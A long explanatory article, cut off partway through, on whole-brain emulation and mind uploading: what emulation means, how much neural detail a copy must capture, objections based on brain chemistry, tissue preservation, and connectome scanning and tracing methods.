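# Whole-brain emulation and mind uploading: feasibility, speed and the values of uploaded people

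## What it means to emulate a brain

Whole-brain emulation is the proposal to scan a brain in enough detail that a computer can run it. The computer would hold a model of the brain's cells and their connections, feed it signals in place of those from the eyes, ears and skin, and calculate from moment to moment what the brain would do next. Mind uploading is the hope that the running model would be a person, perhaps the same person whose brain was scanned. Nobody has emulated a human brain. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, put the number of people working directly on brain emulation at fewer than 500 worldwide.

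### Neurons, spikes and synapses

The brain contains roughly equal numbers of neurons, which do most of the signalling, and glia, which feed and support them. A neuron receives signals along branching fibres called dendrites. When the combined input pushes its voltage past a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that runs down a longer fibre, the axon, towards other cells. Spikes are all much alike, so their timing and frequency carry the information. In the 1920s the English physiologist Edgar Adrian recorded from a single sensory nerve fibre and showed that a stronger stimulus produced more frequent spikes. Neurons in the human cortex often average between 0.5 and 4 spikes a second, and some fire much faster during a task.

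The axon meets the next cell at a synapse, a junction where chemical messengers usually carry the signal across a gap of 20 to 30 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). Synapses vary in strength, and their strength changes with experience. Neuroscientists call this plasticity and think that learning and memory depend on it. The rules by which neurons and synapses change are the brain's update rules, and a model without the long-term ones could not form a lasting new memory. The connectome is the complete wiring diagram of a nervous system. It shows which neurons connect to which, and where, but not the signals passing between them.

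A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Textbooks long gave the number as 100 billion, and the lower figure still has critics. *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (Lent, 2025) answers them by defending the counting method behind it. Most of these neurons, 69 billion, are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the head that takes up a tenth of the brain's volume. The cerebral cortex has about 16 billion.

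Synapses are harder to count. The best estimate is 164 trillion, give or take 17 percent, but it covers only the neocortex, the folded outer sheet that makes up most of the cortex. That is roughly ten thousand synapses per cortical neuron. For the whole brain, Zanichelli and colleagues give only a range of 100 to 1,000 trillion, and AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* gives a narrower one of 180 to 320 trillion. Any calculation that starts from the number of synapses has this uncertainty too.

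### Simulation and emulation

Researchers distinguish between simulating a brain and emulating one, although the terms are interchangeable in everyday speech. They follow *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), which adopted the distinction from computer science. A simulation only has to reproduce a system's outputs, while an emulation must produce them through the same internal causes as the original, at a stated level of detail.

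Software that lets a modern laptop play games written for a 1980s console is an emulator. It tracks what the old machine's memory would contain and what its processor would do with it, but does not model the voltages in its circuits. That level of detail is known to be enough for a console, but nobody yet knows which level is needed for a brain, and the feasibility of whole-brain emulation depends on the answer.

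Sandberg and Bostrom also give a formal version. Describe the original system by a state *x* that changes under inputs *I* according to some rule *f*, and gives off outputs *O* according to another rule *g*:

*x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)),  *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*))

The model has its own state *X* and its own rules *F* and *G*. It simulates the original if it yields the same outputs, to within some tolerance, when started from a matching state and given the same inputs. It emulates the original if, in addition, *F* is the same rule as *f* once each state of the model is paired with one state of the original. This added condition excludes models whose internal workings are unrelated to the original's and whose outputs match only because of the choice of *G*.

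Taken strictly, the definition is too demanding. Circuits of as few as three neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny initial differences grow until two copies have nothing in common. Even a nearly perfect copy of a brain would soon behave differently from the original, despite receiving identical inputs. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a weaker standard, under which the model's errors need only be smaller than the noise already present in a living brain. An emulation that meets this standard will do something the original might well have done, though not exactly what the original would have done.

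Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a large language model trained on somebody's diary. The model will pick up the writer's phrasing and opinions, and may produce new entries that would fool a friend. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make up a plausible one, because it has learned patterns in the text and has nothing of the brain that wrote it. An emulation of the diarist's brain would contain the physical trace of the memory, if one existed, and would either recall the event or report that it couldn't.

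People also invent childhood memories, so a faithful emulation would sometimes be wrong about its past. It would still meet the definition, because it would make the same mistakes as the diarist, for the same reasons.

Sandberg and Bostrom thought that even a recording of everything a person sees, hears and does from birth to death would probably not be enough to emulate that person's brain. They estimated that it would contain less than 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> bits. The brain has at least 10<sup>14</sup> synaptic strengths, scattered over some 10<sup>22</sup> possible pairs of neurons, so the recording would provide at most about two bits per synapse. If the wiring followed no pattern, just specifying which pairs are connected would take more than twenty bits per synapse. Real wiring does follow patterns, so the true shortfall is smaller, but most of the recording would describe the person's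 surroundings rather than the person.

Companies sell chatbots built from a customer's journals and messages, and at least one advertises the result as an upload of the customer's consciousness. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons grants that such systems imitate a person better the more data they get, but still classes them as simulations. Strictly, an upload is an emulation of a particular person's brain. The biological person whose brain was scanned is the original, and fidelity is how closely the upload's activity, learning and behaviour match the original's.

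### From a living brain to a running model

Zanichelli and colleagues divide the work into three steps. First, while the animal or person is alive, researchers record the activity of as many neurons as they can, ideally while also switching particular neurons on or off to see what changes. Second, after death, they map the brain's structure. They fix the brain chemically, cut it into slices often only tens of nanometres thick, photograph each slice under a microscope that can resolve single synapses, and use software to trace every neuron from slice to slice. Third, they build the model. They choose equations for the neurons and synapses, connect them according to the map, adjust the unknown quantities until the model's activity resembles the recordings, and attach a virtual body that sends signals to the emulated brain and moves in response to its commands.

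A map shows that two neurons connect but doesn't settle how strongly one drives the other. The recordings help to estimate that strength, and those held back from the fitting test the finished model. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom were more confident about inferring function from structure. They named scanning the brain, interpreting the scan and running the model as the three capabilities required, with no separate stage of recording from the living brain. Their successors added one because that inference has turned out to be an unsolved problem. The need for recordings is a particular obstacle to human uploading, since nobody knows how to record individual neurons in more than a sliver of a human brain.

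Mapping destroys the brain, so on this route the original is dead before the upload runs. In an older, gentler proposal, surgeons replace neurons one by one with artificial parts while the patient stays awake. Sandberg and Bostrom thought this an unlikely way to begin, because the equipment would have to scan a living, changing brain and connect to it at the same time. They reasoned that anyone who could build such equipment could more easily use it to take a dead brain apart.

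Whole-brain emulation rests on the assumption that one can copy a brain without understanding it. Sandberg and Bostrom think an emulator needs a list of the brain's parts, their arrangement, and knowledge of how each part responds to its neighbours, but not a theory of intelligence or even of why a given patch of cortex is organised as it is. If the parts are right, the model will do whatever the brain does, even if nobody can explain it. Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledge, however, that knowing which properties of a part to measure already takes a fair amount of neuroscience.

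### Where the idea came from

The British scientist J. D. Bernal imagined something close to uploading in *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), in which synthetic parts gradually replace brain cells without interrupting consciousness. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel *The City and the Stars* (1956), a city's computer stores its citizens' minds and gives them new bodies. For decades the idea appeared mainly in fiction and philosophers' thought experiments. It became an engineering question in 1989, when the computer scientist Ralph Merkle worked out what it would take to photograph a whole brain with electron microscopes and analyse the pictures automatically. He thought a complete analysis of a human brain's wiring was only a few decades off. At about the same time, the roboticist Hans Moravec introduced uploading to a wide readership in *Mind Children*, and in 1994 the economist Robin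 Hanson asked what would happen to wages and population if workers could be copied.

The landmark work on brain emulation is the 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, which grew out of a two-day workshop at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in May 2007. Merkle and Hanson attended, along with neuroscientists and specialists in brain scanning. Unlike earlier writers, Sandberg and Bostrom listed the assumptions the plan depends on and looked for ways to test them. A computer must be able to calculate brain activity, or at least every part of it that affects behaviour. There must be some scale below which detail stops mattering. Scientists must be able to understand the parts at that scale well enough to model them, and it must be possible to build a computer that can run the model. Simulating the brain and some portion of the body must be enough to produce accurate behaviour.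 If any of these assumptions is false, trying to build emulations should reveal it.

### Three claims that often run together

"Uploading is possible" can mean at least three things. The philosopher Weber (2023), in *Could you move from your biological body to a computer?*, calls them the technology assumption, the artificial mind assumption and the survival assumption.

Suppose a hospital scans the brain of a woman who has just died, and a year later a computer runs the model. It answers to her name, recognises her brother and finishes a story she had left half told. If its behaviour still matches hers under long and hostile testing, the technology claim is true. The model might nevertheless produce her words without feeling anything, in which case the claim that it has a mind would be false. The survival claim is that the woman herself has woken up in the computer. This could be false even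 if the other two claims are true, because she may have died and left behind somebody very like her.

Sandberg and Bostrom make the same separation in their scale of success, which ranks an emulation that reproduces one individual's characteristic activity below one that has conscious experience and one that continues the original person. They chose not to examine the two higher levels, and Zanichelli and colleagues also leave out consciousness and the preservation of personality, so any progress described in either work is progress on the technology.

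Different questions about emulation depend on different claims. Hanson's economic analysis requires emulations that can do a job, and whether they feel anything doesn't affect the wage rate. How we ought to treat emulations depends heavily on whether they have minds. Only someone deciding whether to be scanned in the hope of living on needs all three claims to be true: that the emulation works, that it has a mind, and that it is the same person.

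### Human desires and good behaviour

Some people also pursue brain emulation because they hope that an AI modeled on the human brain would share human values and so be safer than other kinds. Schons, who led the 2025 report, began with a similar hope but recalls in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* becoming less certain of it, given how fast AI is developing.

The hope is easy to overstate, because "human values" covers two different properties. An agent is aligned, in the demanding sense, if it reliably acts for the good of the people it affects. An agent has human desires if it wants what humans want, which includes company, food and the welfare of their children, but also status, revenge and the defeat of rival groups. Tyrants have human desires without being aligned, while a good guide dog lacks human desires but comes closer to being aligned with its owner than many people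 do.

Copying a brain accurately doesn't ensure that the upload has good values. A perfect upload of a cruel man would also be cruel. Uploading a decent person doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. Most people behave well under particular conditions, such as having neighbours who can challenge them, limited power and a limited lifespan, and an upload might live under very different ones.

### What there is to find out

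Whether anyone can build an upload depends on how much of the brain's detail a copy must include and on the available microscopes, computers and money. The main evidence comes from existing models of worms, flies and pieces of mouse cortex.

A computer could emulate a brain faster or slower than the brain itself runs. An emulation's speed factor is the number of seconds of brain activity it simulates per second of clock time. At a factor of 1, it runs in real time. At a factor of 10, an upload would live through ten days of subjective time, or time as experienced by the emulated mind, in one calendar day. How high the factor could go depends on the hardware.

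Uploading might also change what a person wants. People care about food, warmth, touch, health, sex and not dying. Some of these may be embodiment-dependent concerns, which people have only because their bodies are alive, have needs and will die, or which they experience differently for that reason. An upload would start with the original's habitual desires and a virtual body that might or might not get hungry. It is unclear whether those desires would last and, if they faded, whether concern for people who still have bodies would fade too.

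## How much of a brain has to be copied

The case for thinking whole-brain emulation possible in principle has three premises:

1. What matters about a mind depends on processes in the brain, down to some level of detail.
2. Detail below that level averages out, so a model can leave it out or replace it with a few numbers.
3. Scientists can measure the processes at that level, and a computer can calculate them.

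The difficulty is that all three premises have to hold for the same level of detail. Anyone who thinks mental life is physical can accept the first premise by setting the level at atoms. No finer detail then has to average out, but no instrument could take the measurements. If the level is the wiring diagram, measurement is far easier, but a great deal of finer detail has to average out. Emulation needs a level coarse enough to measure and fine enough to include everything important. Nobody has shown whether the human brain has such a level.

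Dualists reject the first premise at any level, because they think the mind is not physical. Some philosophers of the embodied mind also reject it, because they think a moving body is part of thinking itself. *Everything and More* (Mandelbaum, 2022) is sceptical about emulation but still treats the body as a small obstacle, since anyone able to copy a whole brain could surely add simulated senses and muscles. Whether an emulated brain would feel anything is a separate dispute. For most of what follows, "what matters" means activity, learning and behaviour.

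### From wiring to molecules

A connectome does nothing until somebody adds rules for how the neurons behave. The simplest rules treat each neuron as a single point with one voltage, *V*. In the leaky integrate-and-fire model, the voltage follows

*τ* d*V*/d*t* = −(*V* − *V*<sub>rest</sub>) + *R* *I*

Incoming current *I* pushes the voltage *V* up in proportion to the cell's resistance *R*, while a leak pulls it back towards its resting value over a time set by *τ*. When *V* reaches a threshold, the model registers a spike and resets. This predicts roughly when a neuron fires, but it misses patterns found in many real neurons, such as firing in bursts. A slightly richer model adds a second variable for the cell's recovery and can reproduce bursts. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, based on experiments with the squid's giant nerve fibre, tracks the opening and closing of the channels that let sodium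 and potassium through the cell's membrane. It reproduces the shape of the spike as well as its timing.

A compartment model divides a neuron into connected segments, each with its own voltage and channels, rather than treating the cell as a single point. A branch of a dendrite can then produce a local spike, so two signals arriving together on one branch may have an effect they would not have on separate branches. The most detailed models use thousands of compartments per neuron, but Zanichelli and colleagues report that two to five may be enough for many purposes.

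The level below compartments is molecular and includes receptors, enzymes, calcium and, at the finest scale, atoms. Simulations that follow every atom usually cover picoseconds or nanoseconds, and a few microseconds at best, but an ion channel can take milliseconds to open. Zanichelli and colleagues think simulating even one neuron this way for a useful length of time is unrealistic. They expect atomic simulations to help indirectly, by showing how a type of channel behaves so that a coarser model can represent it with a few numbers.

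Experts have never agreed on how much detail an emulation must copy. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop that led to Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, most participants expected the right level to fall in the wide range between spiking neurons and the cell's metabolism. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* (2026), Jeffrey Brown, an MIT doctoral student who uses AI to reconstruct wiring diagrams, says there is still no scientific consensus on what would be good enough.

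In the meantime, researchers have at least proposed a floor. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web summary of their report, define a "minimal brain emulation" by five requirements:

- it covers nearly all the neurons;
- an accurate map of the synapses constrains its connections;
- it distinguishes diverse types of cell;
- it uses point neurons or something more detailed;
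- it runs at the timescale of spikes.

The requirements define "nearly all" as 95 percent of neurons across 95 percent of the brain's volume, though the full report sets the threshold at 90 percent of neurons. Meeting the requirements makes a model a candidate for emulation but doesn't show that it is faithful.

The list omits learning and neuromodulators, the chemicals that change how neurons respond to one another. A model could therefore qualify as a minimal emulation of a woman's brain but be unable to remember anything that happened after the scan. Schons uses a stricter standard for what he calls a biologically faithful emulation. It adds the growth and pruning of connections, neurons with several compartments, cells other than neurons, interacting neuromodulators and a virtual body.

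### What a wiring diagram leaves out

Davy Deng, another MIT doctoral student in the McGovern Institute's piece, argues that wiring alone can't be enough. Biologists have had the wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans* since 1986, and nobody has reproduced the worm's brain activity from it. Deng wants to add the chemical signature of every connection and recordings of the whole animal as it behaves. Forty years of failure suggests he is right but doesn't prove it, because few people were trying.

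Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, ran a fly's wiring as a network of standard point neurons without training it, and the simulated fly found its way to most sources of odour. Where the model failed, the cause was often something that the wiring map omits. In the model, the neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump could not drive its motor neuron, because in a living fly part of that link is an electrical synapse, through which current passes directly from cell to cell. Adding the link by hand restored the response. Any odour also set off about 68 percent of the cells in a centre for olfactory memory, compared with 5 to 10 percent in a real fly, until the researchers reduced one class of synapse to 15 percent of its apparent strength.

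What a circuit does can depend on properties of its neurons that haven't been measured. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (2026) compares the real wiring of a memory circuit in the fly with scrambled versions. The real wiring does better under two ways of setting those properties and worse under a third.

Modellers also can't recover the missing values just by matching a neuron's normal firing. *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (2026) describes neurons with very different internal settings that behave alike in isolation but respond differently to the same disturbance. An emulation tuned to recordings of a calm brain might therefore respond differently from the original brain when frightened.

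### Fast signals and slow changes

A neuron responds to its inputs within milliseconds, and physiologists have been testing equations for this response against recordings since the 1950s. Over the next few hundred milliseconds or seconds, a synapse in heavy use may temporarily weaken or strengthen. A standard model, in which the synapse has a stock of transmitter that runs down with use and then refills, fits the data well. Researchers still disagree about how much detail to include, but they understand fast signalling fairly well.

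The update rules, which govern slower changes, are not. Synapses alter their strength for hours or longer, and over days and weeks the brain grows new ones and removes old ones. One well-known rule is spike-timing-dependent plasticity. If the sending neuron fires a time Δ*t* before the receiving one, the synapse gets stronger; if it fires after, the synapse gets weaker:

Δ*w* = *A*<sub>+</sub> e<sup>−Δ*t*/*τ*</sup> for Δ*t* > 0,  Δ*w* = −*A*<sub>−</sub> e<sup>Δ*t*/*τ*</sup> for Δ*t* < 0

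Here *w* is the strength of the synapse, the two *A*s set the size of the change, and *τ* is tens of milliseconds. This form of the rule fails when neurons fire in bursts or at high rates, so modellers have added terms for groups of spikes or for the calcium entering the cell. Even the improved versions come mostly from experiments that stimulate cells in artificial patterns. Researchers don't know whether these versions hold during normal brain activity, and most of them leave out hormones, sleep and gene activity.

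Finding better rules is hard because the microscopes that show synapses in full detail require dead tissue, so they can capture each synapse at only one point in time. Light microscopes can follow synapses in a living mouse for weeks, but only a small sample of them.

A modeller can avoid the problem by freezing every synapse at its strength at the time of the scan. A frozen upload could still see, move and answer a question, since those abilities use existing connections. It could also keep track of a conversation for some seconds, perhaps minutes, through activity circulating in the network. Once that activity died away, the upload would have no memory of the conversation, and it would not learn to recognise a new nurse even if it saw her every day. Neither of the two reference models that Zanichelli and colleagues use to estimate computing needs includes long-term plasticity.

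Wrong update rules could be worse than none. Under the basic rule, neurons that are active together strengthen their connections, which leads to runaway growth unless something checks it. Living brains have several such checks. But people probably differ much more in their wiring than in their update rules. If so, biologists would have to work out the rules only once, and could then apply them to everyone with some adjustment for genetic differences.

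### Drugs, genes and missing tissue

Drugs offer some evidence about how exact the rules would have to be, because they change the brain's chemistry while leaving most of its wiring alone. Benzodiazepines, a family of sedatives, strengthen the effect of the brain's main inhibitory transmitter. A patient on one of them may chat with the surgeon throughout a minor operation and remember none of it, which is close to what freezing the synapses would do. SSRIs, a common type of antidepressant, slow the reabsorption of serotonin within hours, but a patient's mood usually takes weeks to lift, probably because much of the improvement depends on slower changes in the brain.

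Evidence from genes and sleep also suggests that molecular details affect thinking and memory. COMT is an enzyme that breaks down dopamine, and its two common versions differ in a single amino acid out of more than two hundred. Some studies have found that people with different versions perform slightly differently, on average, in tests of memory and attention, though others have found little or no difference. Losing a night's sleep impairs memory storage, partly by interfering with the production of the proteins it requires.

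An emulation with no variable for serotonin can't represent the effect of an antidepressant, so a model that leaves out brain chemistry altogether will be wrong about people. But this doesn't mean it must track every molecule. A tablet's molecules spread throughout the brain, and doctors predict their effects, as far as they can, from the dose, which is an average measure that doesn't specify where each molecule ends up. Living brains also replace most of the proteins in a synapse within days or weeks, while memories last for decades, so a memory can't depend on particular molecules staying in place. Both versions of COMT are common in healthy people, so an error as large as the difference between them would change an upload slightly but leave it within the normal human range.

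Brain injuries seem to show that a copy could be much rougher still. Surgeons treating severe epilepsy sometimes remove or disconnect an entire hemisphere, usually in a child, and many of the patients later walk, talk and attend school. Adults can lose a lot of tissue to a stroke or a tumour and still hold a conversation, although a small injury in the wrong place can take away speech or consciousness.

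This is good evidence that thinking doesn't depend on every neuron. We learn less from it about update rules, because an operation removes some cells and leaves the rest with their normal chemistry, including the ability to rewire, which helps children recover. A mistaken update rule in an emulation would affect every synapse it applied to.

The difference arises partly because random errors mostly cancel when a neuron adds up its inputs. Suppose a neuron receives signals through 10,000 equally strong synapses, and a model gets each strength wrong by about 20 percent at random. The neuron's total input is off by only about 20/√10,000, or 0.2 percent. If the model instead makes every synapse 20 percent too strong, the total is 20 percent too high. The fly's sense of smell went wrong in this second way, because a whole class of synapses shared an error.

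Averaging can also fail where it matters which cells connect. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) compares the wiring of a fly larva with random wirings that have the same numbers and strengths of connections. Almost all of them give the same overall level of response, but where a signal travels depends on the exact wiring. Memories are presumably more like the routes signals take than the overall level of response. If so, an emulator could average over many molecules but not over connections.

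### Mandelbaum's objection

Mandelbaum draws a much more pessimistic conclusion from the chemical evidence, arguing that copying a connectome doesn't fix what the mind is like. In Mandelbaum's view, emulation is attractive because it promises that copying the wiring will be enough to copy the mind. But a connectome contains no serotonin, dopamine or neuropeptides, and no hormones from the adrenal glands or sex organs. Even in *C. elegans*, neuromodulators act on every neuron and synapse. They can silence a whole circuit or make a steadily firing neuron fire in bursts. Drugs can quickly make a person sleepy, calm or excited, probably without changing any connections. Since being calm is a psychological state, the same connectome is compatible with different psychological states.

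Mandelbaum sees two remaining options. Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, no matter what it is made of. They can keep their view by looking for those roles below the level of the neuron, in the chemistry, but the lower they look, the more an emulator has to measure and understand. If emulation turns out to require a molecule-for-molecule copy, it is hopeless for the foreseeable future. The other option is the biological theory of consciousness, which the philosopher Ned Block has defended. On this theory, experience requires the specific machinery of living brains, so no program on an ordinary computer would be conscious, however detailed it was. Mandelbaum claims only that nobody has ruled this theory out.

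The objection also matters to people who want uploads only for their work. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so uploads that felt nothing might want nothing and have no reason to work. Many philosophers define a belief partly by how it combines with desires to produce action, and on their accounts uploads without desires wouldn't have beliefs either. Mandelbaum thinks we might end up with giant calculators that nobody knew how to control.

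The best reply is that few researchers propose to copy only the wiring. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap also covers identifying cell types and estimating their parameters. Schons, writing in Asimov Press, says any viable emulation must include hormones and the brain's capacity to rewire itself. Mandelbaum's evidence rules out a connectome-only upload, but an emulation could include much more than the connectome without copying every molecule. For example, it could store the dopamine concentration in each small region as a single number and adjust the neurons there accordingly.

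Copying a brain would be easier if neurons came in a manageable number of types, because measurements of a few neurons of each type could stand in for the rest. In Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung accepts that every neuron is in principle unique, since each has its own arrangement of ion channels. But he hopes that neurons fall into types, much as animals fall into species.

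The point about motivation is weaker if the emulation includes the brain's chemistry. An upload whose emulated dopamine system made it pursue rewards and avoid threats would act like a motivated person. Mandelbaum could insist that this isn't real desire without the feeling, and perhaps it isn't, but the upload would still do the work.

None of this answers the biological theory, which is an objection to using a computer, whatever the level of detail. Its supporters might object less to different hardware. *Duplicating the Brain* describes an organic electronic device that researchers connected to living dopamine cells, so that the dopamine itself changed the strength of the connection. But Mandelbaum would regard a brain built entirely from hardware like ours as a clone, not an emulation.

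Mandelbaum's argument about the timetable is stronger. Brains use hundreds of signalling chemicals, and researchers will have to measure and model each one that turns out to matter separately. People who build emulations may not need a theory of intelligence, but they will need to know much more biology than the word "copying" suggests.

### What can be measured

An emulator can include only what somebody has measured or can infer. *How close are we to building a digital copy* (University of Warwick, 2026) summarises a review in which Ruohan Zhang and colleagues base a "measurement-defined emulation scale" on this limit. The scale relates the fidelity a model can achieve to the resolution and completeness of the measurements behind it, and to how easily researchers can update them. The number of neurons is secondary. A large enough computer can simulate 86 billion neurons, but the simulation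 won't copy any particular person's brain if the connections between them come from population averages.

Zhang's review covers the "digital twin", a model of a living person's brain that takes in new data as the person changes. Zhang recommends building one by combining electron microscopy of small samples, statistical maps of cell types and circuits, and an MRI scan of the person's whole brain. Such a twin might help a doctor choose a treatment, but it would not be an upload. MRI blurs together huge numbers of neurons, so the model would have to fill in most individual synapses from statistics and would lack any memories stored in those synapses.

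Slicing up a dead brain reveals individual synapses, but modellers must infer what each part did from how it looks. Some of this is already possible. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment that measured the electrical strength of synapses in mouse cortex and then imaged the same tissue with an electron microscope. The size of a synapse reliably predicted its strength. Ila Fiete, a neuroscientist at MIT who thinks uploading could be possible, points in the McGovern Institute's piece to early studies that combined wiring diagrams with machine learning to infer what individual neurons do. But those studies relied on existing knowledge of the circuits, which is lacking for most of the brain. The rules by which a synapse changes are harder to infer than its strength, because an image shows how big the synapse was at death, not how it would have changed later.

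## Scanning a whole brain

A scan that shows how neurons connect has to resolve their thinnest parts. The finest axons are about 50 nanometres wide, and most synapses are between 200 and 800 nanometres. Researchers therefore want voxels (three-dimensional pixels) that are 10 to 20 nanometres wide. At 20 nanometres, a human brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres contains 1.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> voxels. If a map of the Earth's whole surface had that many pixels, each pixel would cover a square about 2 millimetres wide.

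### Why the brain has to be dead

No known instrument can produce such a scan of a living brain. Visible light scatters in tissue, and an ordinary light microscope blurs together points less than about 250 nanometres apart. Infrared microscopes can image deeper tissue, but Zanichelli and colleagues put their maximum depth at 1.3 millimetres, and a human brain is about 93 millimetres high. MRI can image the whole brain, but the voxels of the best scanners are about half a millimetre wide, so each has the volume of 125 trillion voxels 10 nanometres wide. Ultrasound could in theory resolve single cell bodies, but only at frequencies that tissue and bone quickly absorb.

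X-rays pass through the skull and have wavelengths short enough to resolve synapses, but finer images need larger doses of radiation. Researchers who resolved individual synapses with X-rays had to cool dead tissue to very low temperatures and set it in a special resin so that it would withstand the beam. Electron beams can image only a thin slice or an exposed surface.

Implants avoid the problem of depth because they are placed close to the cells, but scanning a whole brain would require reaching 86 billion of them. The implant that Neuralink, a brain-interface company, is testing in patients has 1,024 electrodes. Engineers have proposed scattering wireless sensors through the brain. These would be 0.05 to 0.1 millimetres wide, which is larger than most cell bodies, and they would record voltages but not map the connections between cells.

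These are separate obstacles rather than a single law of physics, so an entirely new kind of probe might get around them. It would also have to work on a brain that moves with every heartbeat and in which some synapses change within minutes.

### Preserving the tissue

In laboratory animals, researchers pump a fixative such as formaldehyde through the blood vessels at the moment of death. The chemical links proteins to one another and holds the cells in place. This is harder to do in people, because the time of death is rarely known in advance and decay starts quickly. Technology Networks' *Keeping Brains Cool Could Transform Neuroscience Research* describes a study of fresh human brain tissue from surgery. Gene activity changed after six hours at room temperature, beginning in a class of neurons involved in learning and memory, but did not change after six hours at 4°C. The study measured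 gene activity rather than the wiring between neurons, so it doesn't show whether memories would have been lost, but it suggests that prompt cooling would allow more time to preserve the brain.

The main alternative to fixation is vitrification, in which technicians replace the water in the tissue with a kind of antifreeze and cool the tissue until it turns glassy, without forming ice. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Hirngewebe einfrieren* reports that mouse brain tissue stored this way for several days could send and respond to electrical signals again after thawing. In a region important for learning, the tissue also kept processes that help form memories. Nobody has shown the same for a whole human brain.

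Fixed tissue will never work again, so the dispute is over whether it still holds the information an emulation needs. Optimists argue that long-term memory must be stored in durable structure rather than electrical activity, because patients who are cooled for surgery until that activity stops still wake with their memories. Fixation preserves the shapes of synapses and many of their proteins. Sceptics reply that a cooled brain's chemistry can still work, whereas fixation stops it, lets ions and small molecules wash away, and may alter the proteins that determine how a synapse behaves.

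The neuroscientist Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked more than 300 American physicians how likely it was that preservation under the right conditions could retain enough information to revive someone in the future. The median answer was 25.5 percent, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Afterlife*. Few physicians study how synapses store memories, so the survey is better evidence of how respectable the idea has become than of whether it would work. A more decisive test would be to train an animal, preserve and scan its brain, and work out from the scan what it had learned.

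### Electron microscopes and shape

For electron microscopy, technicians stain the fixed tissue with osmium or another heavy metal, which collects in cell membranes and makes them visible in the image. Some microscopes pass an electron beam through slices typically 30 to 100 nanometres thick. Others scan the face of a block, shave off a thin layer and scan again. The fastest models split the beam into 91 smaller ones and record 100 to 200 million voxels a second, allowing for maintenance and changes of sample.

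The pictures show membranes, synapses and even the tiny sacs that hold transmitter, but very little of the chemistry. Two synapses of the same size and shape may have different receptors and respond differently to the same signal. Electrical synapses are also hard to find, because the gap between the cells is only about 2 nanometres. An electrical synapse was the missing connection in the simulated fly's escape jump.

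### Expansion and molecular labels

Light microscopes can show particular molecules if researchers use antibodies to attach fluorescent dyes to them, but the images are normally too coarse for tracing neurons. Expansion microscopy solves this by enlarging the tissue. Technicians embed a thin section in a gel, treat it so that the tissue can stretch, and add water. The gel swells and pulls the tissue apart evenly. If the tissue grows 16-fold in each direction, two details 16 nanometres apart end up about 250 nanometres apart, which is far enough for an ordinary light microscope to separate them. The volume grows 4,096-fold, so a human brain would become almost 5,000 litres of gel.

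Tavakoli, Lyudchik and colleagues (2025), in *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue*, traced neurons in mouse tissue using LICONN, a method that expands the tissue about 16-fold before imaging. They imaged roughly a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of cortex in six and a half hours. Zanichelli and colleagues judge the tracing about as accurate as the best work with electron microscopes. In the same tissue, Tavakoli's team labelled proteins that distinguish excitatory synapses from inhibitory ones, and another that marks electrical junctions between glia. They also trained software to predict the positions of some synaptic proteins from shape alone, which could reduce the number of rounds of staining needed.

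Labels like these would let modellers determine some of the values they now guess, such as whether a synapse excites or inhibits its target. They would still have to guess others, because researchers have labelled only about twenty proteins in one sample, and a label shows where a receptor is but not how strongly it responds.

### Tracing and proofreading

Software first aligns the images and then works out which voxels belong to the same cell. An axon one millimetre long passes through 50,000 slices, each 20 nanometres thick. If a program had a 99.99 percent chance of following the axon correctly from each slice to the next, it would have less than a 1 percent chance of reaching the end without a mistake. Some mistakes split a neuron into pieces, and others merge parts of different neurons.

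People then have to find and correct the errors. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that checking the nearby branches of one mouse cortical axon takes about 40 hours, which costs about $400 even at $10 an hour. These axons are among the hardest to trace, so the average neuron should cost less to check.

Software has also begun to take over the corrections. *Accelerating Neuron Reconstruction with PATHFINDER*, by Januszewski, Templier and colleagues, describes an AI system that proposes several ways of joining a neuron's fragments and scores how plausible each resulting shape is. On high-quality electron microscope images of mouse cortex, the system let proofreaders cover up to 84 times as much tissue per hour as earlier estimates assumed. It is uncertain whether it does as well on other images.

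Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Autoproof*, trained a program on the corrections people had made to a map of a male fly's nervous system. The program could deliver 90 percent of the value of one proofreading procedure at a fifth of the cost. It also attached 200,000 loose fragments to neurons, which would have taken one person four years. This made the map's connections only 1.3 percentage points more complete, which suggests that the last few percent of a connectome can take a lot of labour.

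### Barcodes

Tracing would be easier if each neuron carried a label that identified it wherever it appeared. Park, Sheridan and colleagues (2025), in *Combinatorial protein barcodes enable self-correcting neuron tracing with nanoscale molecular context*, compare the problem to reading a map of the London Underground. On a black-and-white map it is easy to lose a line where several cross, but colours make each line easy to follow.

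Park's team, much of it at the nonprofit E11 Bio, calls its method PRISM. They injected a mouse's hippocampus, a region important for memory, with viruses carrying the genes for 18 distinguishable proteins. Each infected neuron received a random selection of the genes and made those proteins throughout its branches. The combination of proteins serves as the neuron's barcode, and because each protein is either present or absent, there are 2<sup>18</sup>, or 262,144, possible barcodes. The researchers then expanded slices of the brain fivefold and read the barcodes by repeatedly staining the tissue, photographing it and stripping the stain. They imaged five synaptic proteins in the same way.

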